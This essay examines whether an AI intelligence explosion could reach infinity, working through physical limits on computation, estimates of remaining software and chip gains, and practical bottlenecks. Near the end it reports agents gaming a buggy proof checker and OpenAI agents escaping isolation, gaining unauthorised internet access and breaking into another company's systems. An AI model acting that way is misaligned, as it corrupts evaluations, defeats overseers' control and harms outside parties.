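Working test chips for reversible computing now exist, and they save a modest share of the energy. Vaire, a London company, has come furthest. Kahn (2025) reported in *Fortune* that the company's initial tests suggested its components could halve the electricity needed for many computations.

In August 2025, Vaire tested a complete chip, Ice River, which combines reversible logic with an on-chip power supply that moves energy back and forth. Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy* reports that it drew around 30 per cent less energy than a regular chip performing the same computation. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing* gives energy-recovery factors of 1.41 for a circuit that adds numbers and 1.77 for a simple array of capacitors, which store charge. If these factors are the energy an ordinary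 circuit would use divided by the energy Ice River used, they correspond to savings of 29 and 44 per cent, which would explain both the 30 per cent figure and the earlier hope of halving electricity use.

These figures are weak evidence about a full AI processor. Earley told eeNews Europe that Vaire had kept the first chip's logic simple to concentrate on the power supply, and that a second chip would focus much more on logic. Vaire had apparently not published results from the second chip by late 2026. Its entry for the AI Infra Summit, an industry conference, describes a route to production chips this decade.

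Outside engineers told Science News that Vaire was much closer to a useful reversible chip than anyone before it, but that the technology would take a long time to become mainstream. Aatmesh Shrivastava, a computer engineer at Northeastern University, pointed out that adiabatic computing is slow. Designers can make up for this by packing more chips together, since each gives off less heat, but the extra chips raise the cost.

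## Could any known physics allow unlimited computation in a finite time?

No known physical process allows unlimited computation in a finite time. Quantum mechanics limits how fast a computer's parts can change, and gravity limits how much energy and memory fit into a given space. These limits apply even to a reversible computer, which erases nothing and so could in principle escape Landauer's bound. The workarounds that physicists and philosophers have found need either unlimited energy or a universe that behaves differently from ours.

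### Energy and speed

To carry out an operation, a computer has to move from one state to a distinguishable one. In quantum mechanics, a measurement can reliably tell two states apart only if they are orthogonal. Margolus and Levitin proved in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution* (1998) that a system needs at least h/(4E) seconds to move from one state to an orthogonal one, where E is the system's average energy in joules above its lowest possible level and h is Planck's constant, 6.63 × 10^−34 joule-seconds. One joule therefore allows at most 4/h, or about 6 × 10^33, operations per second.

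The proof is short. A quantum state is a mixture of waves, one for each energy E_n that the system can have, and each wave goes through its cycle E_n/h times a second. If p_n is the weight of each wave, the overlap between the state at the start and the state at time t is

S(t) = Σ p_n e^(−2πiE_n t/h)

The system has reached an orthogonal state when S = 0. For any x that is not negative, cos x ≥ 1 − (2/π)(x + sin x). Applying this to each wave and adding up gives

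Re S ≥ 1 − 4Et/h + (2/π) Im S

where Re S and Im S are the real and imaginary parts of S. When S = 0, both parts are zero, which leaves 0 ≥ 1 − 4Et/h, and therefore t ≥ h/4E.

An older limit used the spread of a system's energy instead of the average. That limit alone would allow very fast changes at a low average energy, because the spread can be very large even when the average is small. Levitin and Toffoli showed in *The fundamental limit on the rate of quantum dynamics* (2009) that systems can come arbitrarily close to the stricter of the two limits, so no stronger limit can be derived from the average and the spread alone. The figure of 6 × 10^33 applies to a system that flips back and forth between two states. For a long series of states that are all different, the maximum is half as high.

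Landauer's bound applies to the energy a machine turns into heat, while this theorem applies to the energy it contains and can keep. A machine at the limit could run forever on the same energy, but it would have to contain twice as much to run twice as fast, and an infinite amount to run infinitely fast.

Hans Bremermann had proposed a similar limit in 1962, usually given as mc²/h, or about 1.4 × 10^50 bits per second for a kilogram of matter. Critics objected that his argument relied on a misreading of the uncertainty principle. The newer theorem has a sound proof and gives a figure only four times higher.

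That figure comes from Seth Lloyd's 2000 paper *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, which calculates what an imaginary one-kilogram laptop could do. If all its mass were available as energy, it would have 9 × 10^16 joules and could perform 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second. The table compares three forms the kilogram could take.

| Form of the computer | Operations per second | Bits of memory |
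|---|---|---|
| Ordinary matter, one bit per atomic nucleus | about 10^40 | about 10^25 |
| Pure radiation in a one-litre box | 5.4 × 10^50 | about 2 × 10^31 |
| Black hole | 5.4 × 10^50 | about 4 × 10^16 |

The radiation in the second row would have a temperature of almost 600 million kelvin, and Lloyd compares it to a thermonuclear explosion. Even if only one operation in ten billion went wrong, the one-litre machine would have to take in and give off about 4 × 10^26 watts to correct the errors, slightly more than the Sun's output. Lloyd concludes that such a machine would have to run more slowly than the theorem allows.

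*Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers* (2025) notes that quantum computers already reach the limit if one counts only the small amount of energy in their logic gates. Ordinary chips are far below it because each of their gates moves millions of electrons.

The theorem is less decisive than these figures suggest, because it limits only how many distinguishable states a system passes through. Stephen Jordan's *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy* (2017) showed that a quantum computer can perform many operations between one such state and the next. In Jordan's design, the computer's state is a long wave spread over many steps of the program. As the wave moves from the start of the program to the end, it passes through only about three distinguishable states, however many steps the program has. The number of operations per second per joule can therefore be arbitrarily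 large.

Jordan doubts that this permits unlimited speed. In the design, speed grows without limit only relative to energy. To make the speed itself unlimited, the forces between the parts would also have to grow without limit. Nobody knows whether another design could avoid this, or whether such a computer could tolerate errors. Jordan expects that deriving a firm limit would also require assuming a maximum density of bits and a maximum signal speed. If bits are as far apart as atoms, about 0.3 nanometres, light takes 10^−18 seconds to travel between them, so neighbouring bits can interact at most about 10^18 times a second.

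### Memory, collapse and signal delay

The physicist Jacob Bekenstein proposed a limit on how much information fits into a space. In the form given in *Dimensional Equations of Entropy* (2015), converted into bits, a sphere of radius R that contains energy E can hold at most

2πRE/(ħc ln 2) bits

where ħ is h/2π and c is the speed of light. For a kilogram in a litre, this is about 10^42 bits, far more than the 10^31 that Lloyd estimated for radiation.

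Adding energy raises the limits on both memory and speed, but too much energy in one place collapses into a black hole. A sphere of radius R collapses when its mass reaches Rc²/2G, where G is the gravitational constant. For a one-litre sphere, that is about seven times the mass of the Earth. With that mass, it could hold 7 × 10^67 bits and, by Lloyd's estimate, perform 2 × 10^76 operations per second. The mass at which a sphere collapses is proportional to its radius, so a sphere ten times as wide could perform at most ten times as many operations per second.

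Bekenstein derived the memory limit from a thought experiment about matter falling into a black hole, which left its basis uncertain. *Relative entropy and the Bekenstein bound* (2008) proves a version of it within quantum field theory. A machine could not get around this version by using more kinds of particle, because the stored state becomes harder to tell apart from empty space as the number of kinds grows. According to *Relative Entropy and Holography* (2013), the proof needs only quantum mechanics and special relativity. But *What exactly does Bekenstein bound?* (2023) cautions that the proven version does not perfectly capture Bekenstein's original idea of a limit set by size and energy.

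Signals also take time to cross a machine. Light takes a third of a nanosecond to cross Lloyd's one-litre computer, and each bit could flip several billion times in that period. The computer would therefore work more like a huge number of separate computers that rarely exchange signals than like one very fast mind.

A smaller machine has shorter delays, but shrinking it far enough also produces a black hole. A one-kilogram machine would become one at roughly a trillionth of the width of a proton, when a signal could get round it in about the time a bit takes to flip. The black hole would evaporate after about 10^−19 seconds, having performed at most 10^32 operations. Lloyd suggests that its answer might be in the radiation it gave off, but says that only a theory of quantum gravity, which physicists do not yet have, could settle whether this is possible.

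### Expanding through space

A civilisation could get round the limits on a single machine by building more machines elsewhere. But nothing travels faster than light, so after t years it can have reached at most a sphere with a radius of t light years. The volume of that sphere, and so the amount of matter and energy in it, grows as t³. Ord calls growth beyond the solar system "slow and cubic".

In the family dA/dt = kA^r, cubic growth corresponds to r = 2/3, which is slower than exponential. Between year 100 and year 200, the available resources rise eightfold, or three doublings. The next three doublings take 200 years, and the three after that take 400. In a flat galaxy like the Milky Way, once the sphere is wider than the disc is thick, resources grow only as the square of time.

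In the doubling series, expanding to other stars would not help, because the blow-up comes after four years and the nearest star beyond the Sun is 4.2 light years away. The process would be limited to the solar system, almost all of whose mass is in the Sun. Even on the extremely generous assumption that the Sun's whole mass computed at Lloyd's limit for all four years, the total would be finite, about 10^89 operations.

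In *Computational capacity of the universe*, Lloyd applied the same limits to the observable universe. *Ultimate Intelligence Part II* (2015) reports his result that the universe may have performed at most 10^120 operations on 10^90 bits since it began. *The Observer World* (2026) gives a similar figure of 10^121 operations and says the observable universe could never hold more than 10^122 bits.

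### Zeno machines

A Zeno machine applies the doubling series to single steps of computation. Its first step takes half a second and each later step takes half as long as the previous one, so it would complete infinitely many steps in one second. *On the Possibilities of Hypercomputing Supertasks* (2025) traces the idea to the mathematician Hermann Weyl in 1927.

Such a machine could do things that no ordinary computer can. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. A Zeno machine could run the program and see whether it had stopped by the end of the second. *Zeno machines and hypercomputation* points out that it could not answer the same question about other Zeno machines, and that its state at the end may be undefined, as with Thomson's lamp. According to *Is Feasibility in Physics Limited by Fantasy Alone?* (2009), a Zeno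 machine would also need infinite memory to solve problems that ordinary computers can't.

The machine would break down before the end of the second. If its parts move a fixed distance at each step, they soon have to move faster than light. If they shrink instead, quantum effects come to dominate, as *Computability and Complexity of Unconventional Computing Devices* (2017) explains. *The Church-Turing thesis as a guiding principle for physics* argues that no accepted principle forbids using more energy to make steps shorter, at least down to some limit such as the Planck scale. The machine would be close to that limit by step 143, which lasts 9 × 10^−44 seconds, nearly as short as the Planck time. Because each step takes half as long as the one before, it needs twice as much energy by the Margolus–Levitin theorem. Step 143 therefore needs about two billion joules, roughly the energy in a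 full tank of petrol. Light travels less than 3 × 10^−35 metres during that step, and so much energy in so small a space would form a black hole.

The machine would therefore complete only about 142 steps. An ordinary processor gets through that many in about 50 billionths of a second.

### Watching an endless computation finish

General relativity seems to offer another way. The computer runs at ordinary speed for ever, and someone else sees the result after a finite time because their clocks run at different rates. Suppose a traveller accelerates away at the strength of Earth's gravity for ten years by the ship's clock. A computer that coasted to the same meeting point would have run for about 169 years, so the traveller would in effect have had a computer 17 times as fast.

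In a Malament–Hogarth spacetime, this factor is infinite. The computer can run forever by its own clock, yet signals from every point on its path can reach an observer before a fixed moment in the observer's life. *Non-Turing computations via Malament-Hogarth space-times* gives an example in which the computer checks the consequences of the standard axioms of mathematics one by one and sends a signal if it finds a contradiction. If no signal has arrived by that moment, the observer knows that the axioms are consistent.

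In some well-known solutions of Einstein's equations, an observer can receive all the results of an endless computation in a finite time by their own clock. One of these solutions is the simplest model of a rotating black hole that lasts forever. The computer stays outside while the observer falls in. The black hole has a second horizon inside the first, and by the time the observer reaches it, every signal the computer will ever send has arrived.

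Borsten and Kim (2026) examined this plan and several like it in *Limits to Computational Acceleration Imposed by Quantum Field Theory and Quantum Gravity*, and found that quantum effects would prevent each one from working. A real black hole eventually evaporates. An operator could prevent this by surrounding it with radiation at the same temperature, but the computer would also be exposed to that radiation. Very energetic particles are rare at a low temperature, but over an infinite time one would almost certainly hit the computer and destroy it. The observer would probably not survive either, since calculations suggest that energy builds up without limit at the inner horizon.

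Borsten and Kim infer a general limit from these cases. The logarithm of the speed-up can grow only in proportion to the observer's own time, at a rate set by the energies that the observer and the computer can withstand. This rules out an infinite speed-up in a finite time but allows enormous finite ones. An observer who could survive room temperature might in principle gain a speed-up factor with about 50 trillion digits in one second, although that would take an acceleration of nearly 10^22 times Earth's gravity.

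Part of their case rests on unproven conjectures about quantum gravity. They also leave out an observer made purely of information, who could travel as a light signal and experience no time. A simpler method for a mind that runs as software would be for an operator to pause it until the computer had finished.

None of this would speed up the computer, which would still need endless time by its own clock. It would also need endless energy if it kept erasing results, or endless memory if it kept storing them. Anyone who stayed behind with it would wait forever, so these spacetimes could not produce a blow-up on a particular calendar date. Many physicists also doubt that such spacetimes could exist, because a kind of determinism fails in them. As *A quantum-information-theoretic complement to a general-relativistic implementation of a beyond-Turing computer* (2014) explains, even a complete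 description of the universe at one time does not fix everything that happens later.

### Tipler's Omega Point

Frank Tipler's proposal comes closest to the doubling series. It requires a universe that stops expanding and collapses, ending at a finite date. During the collapse, temperature and available energy rise without limit, so thought can keep getting faster and minds have infinite subjective time before the end.

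The minds would also have to stay in contact. In most models of a collapsing universe, regions lose contact before the end because light no longer has time to cross between them. *Intelligent Life in Cosmology* (Tipler, 2007) describes a collapse in which light circles the universe infinitely many times and all regions meet in a single final point, the Omega Point. A universe is extremely unlikely to collapse this way by itself, so intelligent life would have to steer it. In *The Ultimate Future of the Universe, Black Hole Event Horizons, Holography*, Tipler uses Misner's work on contracting universes to argue that this would take infinitely many interventions.

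The physicists George Ellis and David Coule objected that Bekenstein's bound rules this out, since a universe that shrinks to nothing can hold no information at its end. Tipler answers in *Genesis* that the bound cannot take that form in a universe whose regions all stay in causal contact. If it did, the second law of thermodynamics would fail during the collapse at energies far below the Planck scale, where physicists expect both the law and the bound to hold. This reply is fair, but it does not show that life could steer a universe or that machines could work at unlimited temperatures.

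The more serious problem is that our universe does not appear to be heading for a collapse. Astronomers discovered in the late 1990s that its expansion is speeding up, and the Omega Point cannot occur if that continues. Tipler's model would be possible only if whatever drives the acceleration faded and gravity then reversed the expansion. *Closed Universes With Black Holes But No Event Horizons* (Tipler, Graber and colleagues, 2018) describes a hypothetical energy field that could produce the ending the model requires.

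### Endless thought from finite energy

In the doubling series, a mind gets infinite subjective time in four years by using infinite energy. In *Time without end* (1979), Freeman Dyson asked whether life could instead think forever on a finite store of energy by slowing down as the universe cooled.

Dyson assumed that a creature's speed of thought and the energy each thought uses are both proportional to its temperature T, so the power it needs is proportional to T². A cold creature cannot radiate its waste heat fast enough to think continuously, so it has to hibernate for longer and longer periods as it cools. If the share of time it spends awake is also proportional to T, its average rate of thought falls as T² and its average power as T³.

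Suppose the creature's temperature falls as t^(−0.4). Its rate of thought then falls as t^(−0.8) and its power use as t^(−1.2), so over all time its total thought is infinite but its total energy use is finite. Each doubling of its total thought eventually takes 32 times as much calendar time as the one before. In a universe whose expansion is slowing, background radiation cools as t^(−2/3), according to *The Ultimate Fate of Life in an Accelerating Universe*, which is fast enough for this plan. Dyson also found that distant societies could stay in touch by radio forever, although he told Web of Stories that their messages would get slower and slower.

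In *Life, The Universe, and Nothing*, Lawrence Krauss and Starkman argue that the scheme fails. If the universe's expansion keeps accelerating at a constant rate, as it would with Einstein's cosmological constant, space has a minimum temperature of about 2 × 10^−30 kelvin. A creature could cool below that only with a refrigerator, which uses energy. The power it needed would therefore stop falling, and its stored energy would run out.

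They add objections that apply even if the universe's expansion does not accelerate. Hibernating creatures need alarm clocks, and every alarm clock eventually fails. A mind with finite memory can have only a finite number of different thoughts, so it must either repeat itself or erase old memories, which releases heat. Dyson later replied that life could continue if it worked like an analogue computer instead of a digital one. *The Beginning and the End* (2013) accepts this reply for a universe whose expansion slows, but not for one whose expansion keeps accelerating.

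Waiting would still allow far more computation. At the minimum temperature, Landauer's bound would allow energy equivalent to the Sun's whole mass to erase about 10^100 bits. This is about 100 billion times the number of operations the same mass could perform in four years at Lloyd's limit.

### How firm the limits are

All these limits rest on current physics, and someone who expects superintelligence can reply that it might discover new physics. Some supposed limits on computing have already turned out not to hold. In the 1950s the mathematician John von Neumann speculated that every logical operation must release at least kT ln 2 of heat, but Landauer and Bennett later showed that this was wrong. Jordan's design also undermined the belief that energy alone sets a maximum speed for computation.

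The limits near the Planck scale are the least certain, because no experiment has tested quantum mechanics and gravity together there. A better theory could make these limits stricter. *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* argues that gravity limits the accuracy of any clock, which would reduce Lloyd's figure by a factor of a thousand for parallel computing and a billion for serial computing.

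Quantum computers may provide some evidence. *Probing the Planck scale with quantum computation* (2026) considers theories in which nature is fundamentally a non-quantum computation that performs at most one operation per Planck volume in each Planck time. That would allow roughly 10^148 operations per cubic metre per second. Planned commercial machines should exceed this rate, measured by the number of non-quantum operations needed to simulate them. If they work as designed, that would be strong evidence against such theories. If they fail, that would suggest a limit that quantum mechanics does not predict.

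Reaching infinity would require physics with no limit on computing speed. New physics that only raised the limit would barely change the date at which a machine reached it. If a machine on the hyperbola would reach its maximum speed one second before the blow-up, raising that maximum a trillionfold would mean reaching it a trillionth of a second before.

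## Where would growth stop in practice, and how much would have changed by then?

Growth would probably slow first at the steps that faster thinking cannot speed up, such as training runs and chip manufacture, and stop later at a limit on software or hardware. By rough estimates, the highest of these limits is many orders of magnitude above today's AI, so growth could stay finite and still change a great deal.

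### Estimates of the remaining room

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) measures the room for growth in effective compute, the amount of computing available multiplied by how efficiently software uses it. The note, which Forethought calls rough, leaves aside regulation and other human constraints.

| Source of growth | Room left, in orders of magnitude |
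|---|---|
| Better software | about 12 |
| Better chips of the present kind | about 2 |
| Better chips, up to Landauer's bound | about 6 |
| More chips, using energy captured on Earth | about 5 |
| More chips, using the Sun's whole output | about 14 |

Software and better chips together give 18 orders of magnitude. Building more chips would add five with energy captured on Earth, for a total of 23, or 14 with the Sun's whole output, for a total of 32. The 14 include those five, and the six orders for better chips include the first two.

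The software estimate starts by comparing AI training with human learning. A human brain performs about 10^24 operations in a lifetime of learning. Forethought projected that OpenAI would train GPT-6 with about 10^29 operations, and assumed that the finished model would do as much useful work per operation as a brain. The brain would then have learned with 100,000 times fewer operations, so training could become at least five orders of magnitude more efficient. Brains are unlikely to be the best possible learners, since people spend little of their lives in focused study and evolution had to work within biological constraints. Davidson and Houlden put the further gain at 4 to 10 orders of magnitude, which makes the total 9 to 15, with a midpoint of 12.

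Much of this is guesswork, because GPT-6 did not exist when Forethought wrote the note and nobody has measured how far a learner could surpass the brain. In an online discussion of their paper, either Davidson or Houlden agreed with critics that the uncertainty about this ceiling is much wider than the range in their simulations. He thought a week of research and expert interviews could substantially improve the estimate.

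Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, argues in *The least understood driver of AI progress* that much past software progress may have come from better training data. This suggests that a loop that improved only its algorithms, on a fixed number of chips, could stop well short of 12 orders of magnitude. Gundlach and colleagues' finding that most of the measured gains depended on larger models suggests the same.

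The estimate for present chips has a firmer basis. In *Limits to the energy efficiency of CMOS microprocessors*, Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) modelled the energy that a conventional chip needs for one arithmetic operation. Each operation takes between 30 and 3,000 transistor switches, and the wires between the transistors have to charge and discharge. Ho and colleagues chose a plausible range for each quantity, such as the energy per switch, the length of the wires and the voltage, and drew values at random from those ranges. The lowest energy per switch they allowed was about ten times Landauer's bound.

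The middle result was about 200 times the efficiency of the H100, a widely used Nvidia AI chip. Ho and colleagues summarise the range as 50 to 1,000 times. That range covers about one standard deviation either side of the middle, so under their model there is roughly a one-in-three chance that the limit lies outside it. Computers have become about a quadrillion times more energy-efficient since ENIAC in 1946, which is some 50 doublings. A further 200-fold gain would add fewer than eight more.

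Getting from there to Landauer's bound would require a different kind of chip. Forethought assumes that one arithmetic operation on 8-bit numbers erases about ten bits, so a joule would allow at most 3 × 10^19 operations. Today's best chips manage about 10^13 per joule, 6.5 orders of magnitude below that limit. Reversible chips might exceed it.

*From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), puts recent gains in software efficiency at 3-fold to 6-fold a year. If that pace held steady, with no explosion, 12 orders of magnitude of room for software improvement would last 15 to 25 years.

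### Sixty doublings with a minimum round

Eighteen orders of magnitude is about 60 doublings. In the original doubling series, the 60th doubling ends about 10^−10 seconds before the blow-up date at year 4. A mind that sped up with the process would have lived 120 subjective years by then. The ceiling keeps growth from reaching infinity, but growth would stop too close to year 4 for a human with a stopwatch to measure the difference.

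A minimum length for each round makes much more difference. Suppose no round can take less than a week. The first seven doublings still follow the series, and the seventh takes about 11 days. The eighth would take less than six days in the series, but the minimum makes it and every later doubling take a week. At year 4, AI is 256 times as capable as at the start, whereas without the minimum it would have reached the ceiling of 10^18. With the minimum, AI keeps doubling every week and reaches the ceiling about a year later.

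The next table gives the result for other minimum lengths.

| Shortest possible round | Doublings before the minimum applies | When the 60th doubling ends |
|---|---|---|
| None | all 60 | 10^−10 seconds before year 4 |
| 1 day | 10 | 7 weeks after year 4 |
| 1 week | 7 | 1 year after year 4 |
| 1 month | 5 | 4.5 years after year 4 |
| 3 months | 4 | 14 years after year 4 |

The minimum length of a round affects when growth ends far more than the height of the ceiling does. If the true ceiling were a thousand times lower, growth in the weekly version would end ten weeks earlier. Raising the minimum from a week to three months delays the end by 13 years.

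This heavily simplified example assumes that every round doubles capability, although a round might achieve much more or, as research gets harder, much less. It also treats software and chips alike. About 40 of the 60 doublings would come from software and 20 from chips, and nobody can replace the world's AI chips every week. If the software doublings came first, they would finish about seven months after year 4. If each chip doubling then took a year, the 20 chip doublings would take another 20 years.

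The gains could not all go into speed either, because at 10^18 times human speed, light would travel only about the distance between two neighbouring atoms in a subjective second. Most of the improvement would have to produce more minds, or better ones. In the example, growth continues at full pace until it hits the ceiling, but a real system would probably slow down as it got close.

### From human speed to a plateau

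Ord expects an explosion to run into these two limits one after the other, first the minimum round and then the ceiling. He describes four phases:

1. People do the research, and capability grows exponentially at human speed.
2. AI does more and more of the work. Rounds get shorter and the growth rate climbs, so growth is super-exponential.
3. Rounds reach their minimum length. Growth is exponential again, but much faster than in the first phase.
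4. Capability approaches a ceiling and levels off.

In the weekly example, the second phase lasts almost four years and the third about one. The third phase is exponential only if each round improves capability by the same percentage.

There might be little warning of the ceiling, because growth slows only slightly at first. Suppose capability follows a standard S-shaped curve and initially doubles every week. When its growth rate has fallen by only 10 per cent, capability would pass the ceiling in about three more weeks if it kept doubling weekly.

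Ord stresses that the plateau could be well below the best possible mind. Growth might stop at the best silicon chip or the best neural network, even if other designs could do better. AI could lack training data on things people rarely write down, and the starting system might have flaws that stop self-improvement early. Different intelligence explosions could therefore end at different levels, and forecasts that assume they end in a perfectly rational AI may be badly wrong.

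### Training time and human tasks

The software ceiling is unlikely to be the first limit. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates how quickly progress could accelerate once AI did all AI research. Its co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic. The paper uses average values from published estimates of the returns to research, and assumes that software first doubles in 4.5 months and that each doubling takes 76 per cent as long as the one before. On these assumptions, progress would be ten times as fast as today after about a year and a half. With the same values, the continuous equation reaches that speed after 15 months, less than two months before its blow-up date.

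Software would need to become about 360 times more efficient to reach that point, which is less than three of Forethought's 12 orders of magnitude. By then its efficiency would be doubling every two weeks, but a large training run can take three months or more. If every gain had to wait for such a run, each run would have to make software about a hundred times more efficient to keep that pace.

Chan and colleagues say their figure holds only if no other bottleneck emerges. Nobody has direct evidence of how far developers could shorten or avoid the wait for training.

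Tasks that only people can do could also limit the loop early. Tadepalli's 370-fold limit, for AI that can do nine-tenths of research tasks, comes from a general formula:

maximum capacity = L / (1 − α)^(1/(1−σ))

Here L is the number of human researchers, α is the share of tasks that AI can do, and σ measures how easily tasks substitute for one another. If α rises from 0.9 to 0.99, the maximum rises from 370 to about 130,000 times what the researchers could do alone. The last few human tasks therefore greatly limit the maximum, but that limit rises steeply as AI learns to do them.

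### Experiments and data

Genewein and colleagues expect the wait for experiments to matter most in the physical world, because chemical reactions and biological processes happen at their own pace. Simulations can replace some of these experiments, but not those on systems too complex to simulate accurately.

Alexander Lerchner, one of the report's contributors, suggests a more radical limit, that AI trained mainly on human writing may be unable to form new basic concepts. Genewein and colleagues doubt that a model trained only on the science of Newton's predecessors could have worked out general relativity. If new concepts required slow contact with the physical world, AI could improve only as fast as experimental science. Nobody has tested this hypothesis on that scale. The report's list of AI's mathematical discoveries in 2026 shows that systems trained largely on human work can go well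 beyond it, at least in mathematics, where proofs need no laboratory.

According to Chan and colleagues, the supply of internet text is on track to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current rate of AI progress. Developers already work around this shortage in mathematics and coding, where a model can generate its own attempts and a program can check them. AI research has many such checks, but feedback in biology is slower and more expensive.

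How serious a data shortage would be depends on how software progress works. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) cites an argument that most new algorithms help models learn more from the same data, in which case data might not hold progress back. But Epoch AI suggests that much past progress came from better data, which would make a shortage more serious. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) reports Zenil's argument that language models cannot improve without limit by training on their own output, and that they would need either a continuing supply of outside information or a way to build explicit symbolic models. A proof checker or a laboratory can supply outside information, so the argument does not rule out long-lasting improvement.

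A loop also needs a reliable way to tell better systems from worse ones. Genewein and colleagues describe a simulated mathematics conference in which agents had to prove increasingly difficult conjectures. One agent found a bug in the automated proof checker that let it rewrite a problem as a trivial one. Some agents copied the trick, while others objected and tried to alert the organisers. If developers trained AI on scores from a checker with a bug like this, the scores would keep rising after real ability had stopped improving.

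### Chips, power and human choice

Chip manufacture and power would matter less at first, because software can improve without new hardware. Eth and Davidson give this as a reason a software explosion could be especially fast. Once software gains ran out, further growth would depend on physical manufacturing, which AI cannot speed up without limit. Adding chips would not always bring a proportional gain either, because as models grow, chips can spend more of their time moving data than calculating.

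Electricity would soon limit the number of chips. Forethought estimated in early 2025 that AI used 0.1 to 0.3 per cent of the world's electricity. AI's consumption could grow about a hundredfold, or fewer than seven doublings at constant efficiency, before it took 10 to 30 per cent. Further growth would need far more generating capacity. To reach its five orders of magnitude, Forethought assumes that solar power on Earth eventually increases the whole economy's energy supply about 3,000-fold.

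People might also stop the process on purpose. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter considers disinclination the most likely obstacle to a singularity, though not a very likely one. Genewein and colleagues say a serious accident or a public backlash could lead governments to cap progress, but competition between companies and countries would work against a cap. OpenAI's two-week pause of some training in July 2026 shows that a company can stop part of the loop briefly, but it is weak evidence about whether rivals would all stop for years.

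### Whether a finite limit makes growth safe

Some limit would certainly prevent a literal infinity, but Sandberg thinks a model that predicts one can still be useful without holding for all time. He compares such models with Newton's and Einstein's theories of gravity, which also contain infinities and which physicists still use wherever they work. This is a good reply to anyone who dismisses the models only because they predict an infinity, but it does not show that the models fit actual growth.

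Hutter accepts that physics probably rules out a true singularity. But he argues that today's computers are so far from the physical limits that turning the Earth into the best possible computer would still produce a vastly different world. He also allows that engineering problems could stop growth much earlier, and compares the result in that case to the changes Robin Hanson finds in economic history. Hanson estimates that the economy doubled every 250,000 years before farming, every 900 years once farming began, and every 15 years in the industrial era. Both changes transformed how people lived, though neither involved an infinity. Another such jump could bring the doubling time down to a month or a week.

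Ord's argument needs even less growth. Suppose AI made research ten times as fast and the acceleration then stopped. The shape of the curve would stay the same, but each year would bring as much progress as a decade did before. At that speed, the 15 to 25 years of room for software progress would be used up in 18 to 30 months.

The size of the AI workforce could also matter before any long explosion. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10^13 tokens, or small pieces of text, a day. In one set of tests, AI systems used about 500,000 tokens on research tasks that took up to eight hours. If an expert-level AI researcher needed no more than that for a day's work, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million such researchers. With a margin of a factor of ten either way, the range is 2 million to 200 million, compared with the few thousand researchers that leading companies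 employ. Many of the AI researchers might duplicate one another's work or wait for experiments, so research would not necessarily go thousands of times faster.

A bottleneck can slow protective measures more than it slows the danger. Chan and colleagues give the example of AI that speeds up the design of both viruses and vaccines. A virus spreads by itself, whereas people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each recipient. Human oversight also runs on outside time, so it has the same problem. In computer security, attack and defence might both speed up, so the balance between them could change less.

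Hutter distinguishes two kinds of explosion. An inward explosion gets more computing out of the same matter, and Forethought's 18 orders of magnitude from software and better chips would be growth of this kind. An outward explosion turns more and more matter into computers. Hutter sees only the outward kind as a threat to outsiders, because it competes with them for resources.

That seems too reassuring for AI systems connected to networks people depend on. In 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents were supposed to work on cybersecurity tests in isolation. Chan and colleagues report that the agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, gained internet access without permission and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. They did this without an intelligence explosion and without taking over more matter.

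Developers or governments could also set a minimum length for each round. Ord mentions possible restrictions such as enforced pauses and limits on how much capability may rise each month. In the table above, a three-month minimum would delay the end of growth by 13 years compared with a weekly one. But this works only if no round can more than double capability, so a minimum length would also need a limit on the gain per round.

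### The case for an early stop

Some sceptics expect growth to stop long before physical limits or minimum rounds matter. The computer scientist Toby Walsh argued in 2016 that an AI might improve itself infinitely many times while its intelligence stayed below a fixed bound. If each gain were half the previous one, for example, the gains would total only twice the first. Yampolskiy replied in *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017) that shrinking gains can also add up to infinity, as in the series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …. This is correct, but that series needs about 272 million terms to reach 20, so a loop with such gains would look much like Walsh's for as long as anyone could observe it.

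Yampolskiy also argued that physical limits may be too far away to affect what people see. Forethought's figures support this, but they provide little evidence about the nearer obstacles that Walsh had in mind.

*Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) objects that in the sixty years since Good described an intelligence explosion, no system had shown sustained, open-ended self-improvement without human help. This is weaker evidence against a future explosion than it sounds, because for nearly all of that time no machine could do AI research at all. The situation has also changed since the paper appeared. Chan and colleagues report that the share of Anthropic's research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August.

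The sceptics are still right that partial automation is not an explosion. *What Improves, Who Drives It* points out that even if AI becomes better at improving AI over a few generations, the gains need not keep accelerating. Genewein and colleagues, who take the possibility of superintelligence seriously, also allow that self-improvement could fizzle out fairly quickly.

Even if the most advanced systems stopped getting more capable, existing abilities could become far cheaper. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better chips and more efficient software could cut the computing cost of a fixed AI task at least fourfold a year. At a fourfold rate, work that costs a billion dollars today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. Almost anyone could then afford tasks that only a large company can afford now, although the price would stop falling if efficiency stopped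 improving too.
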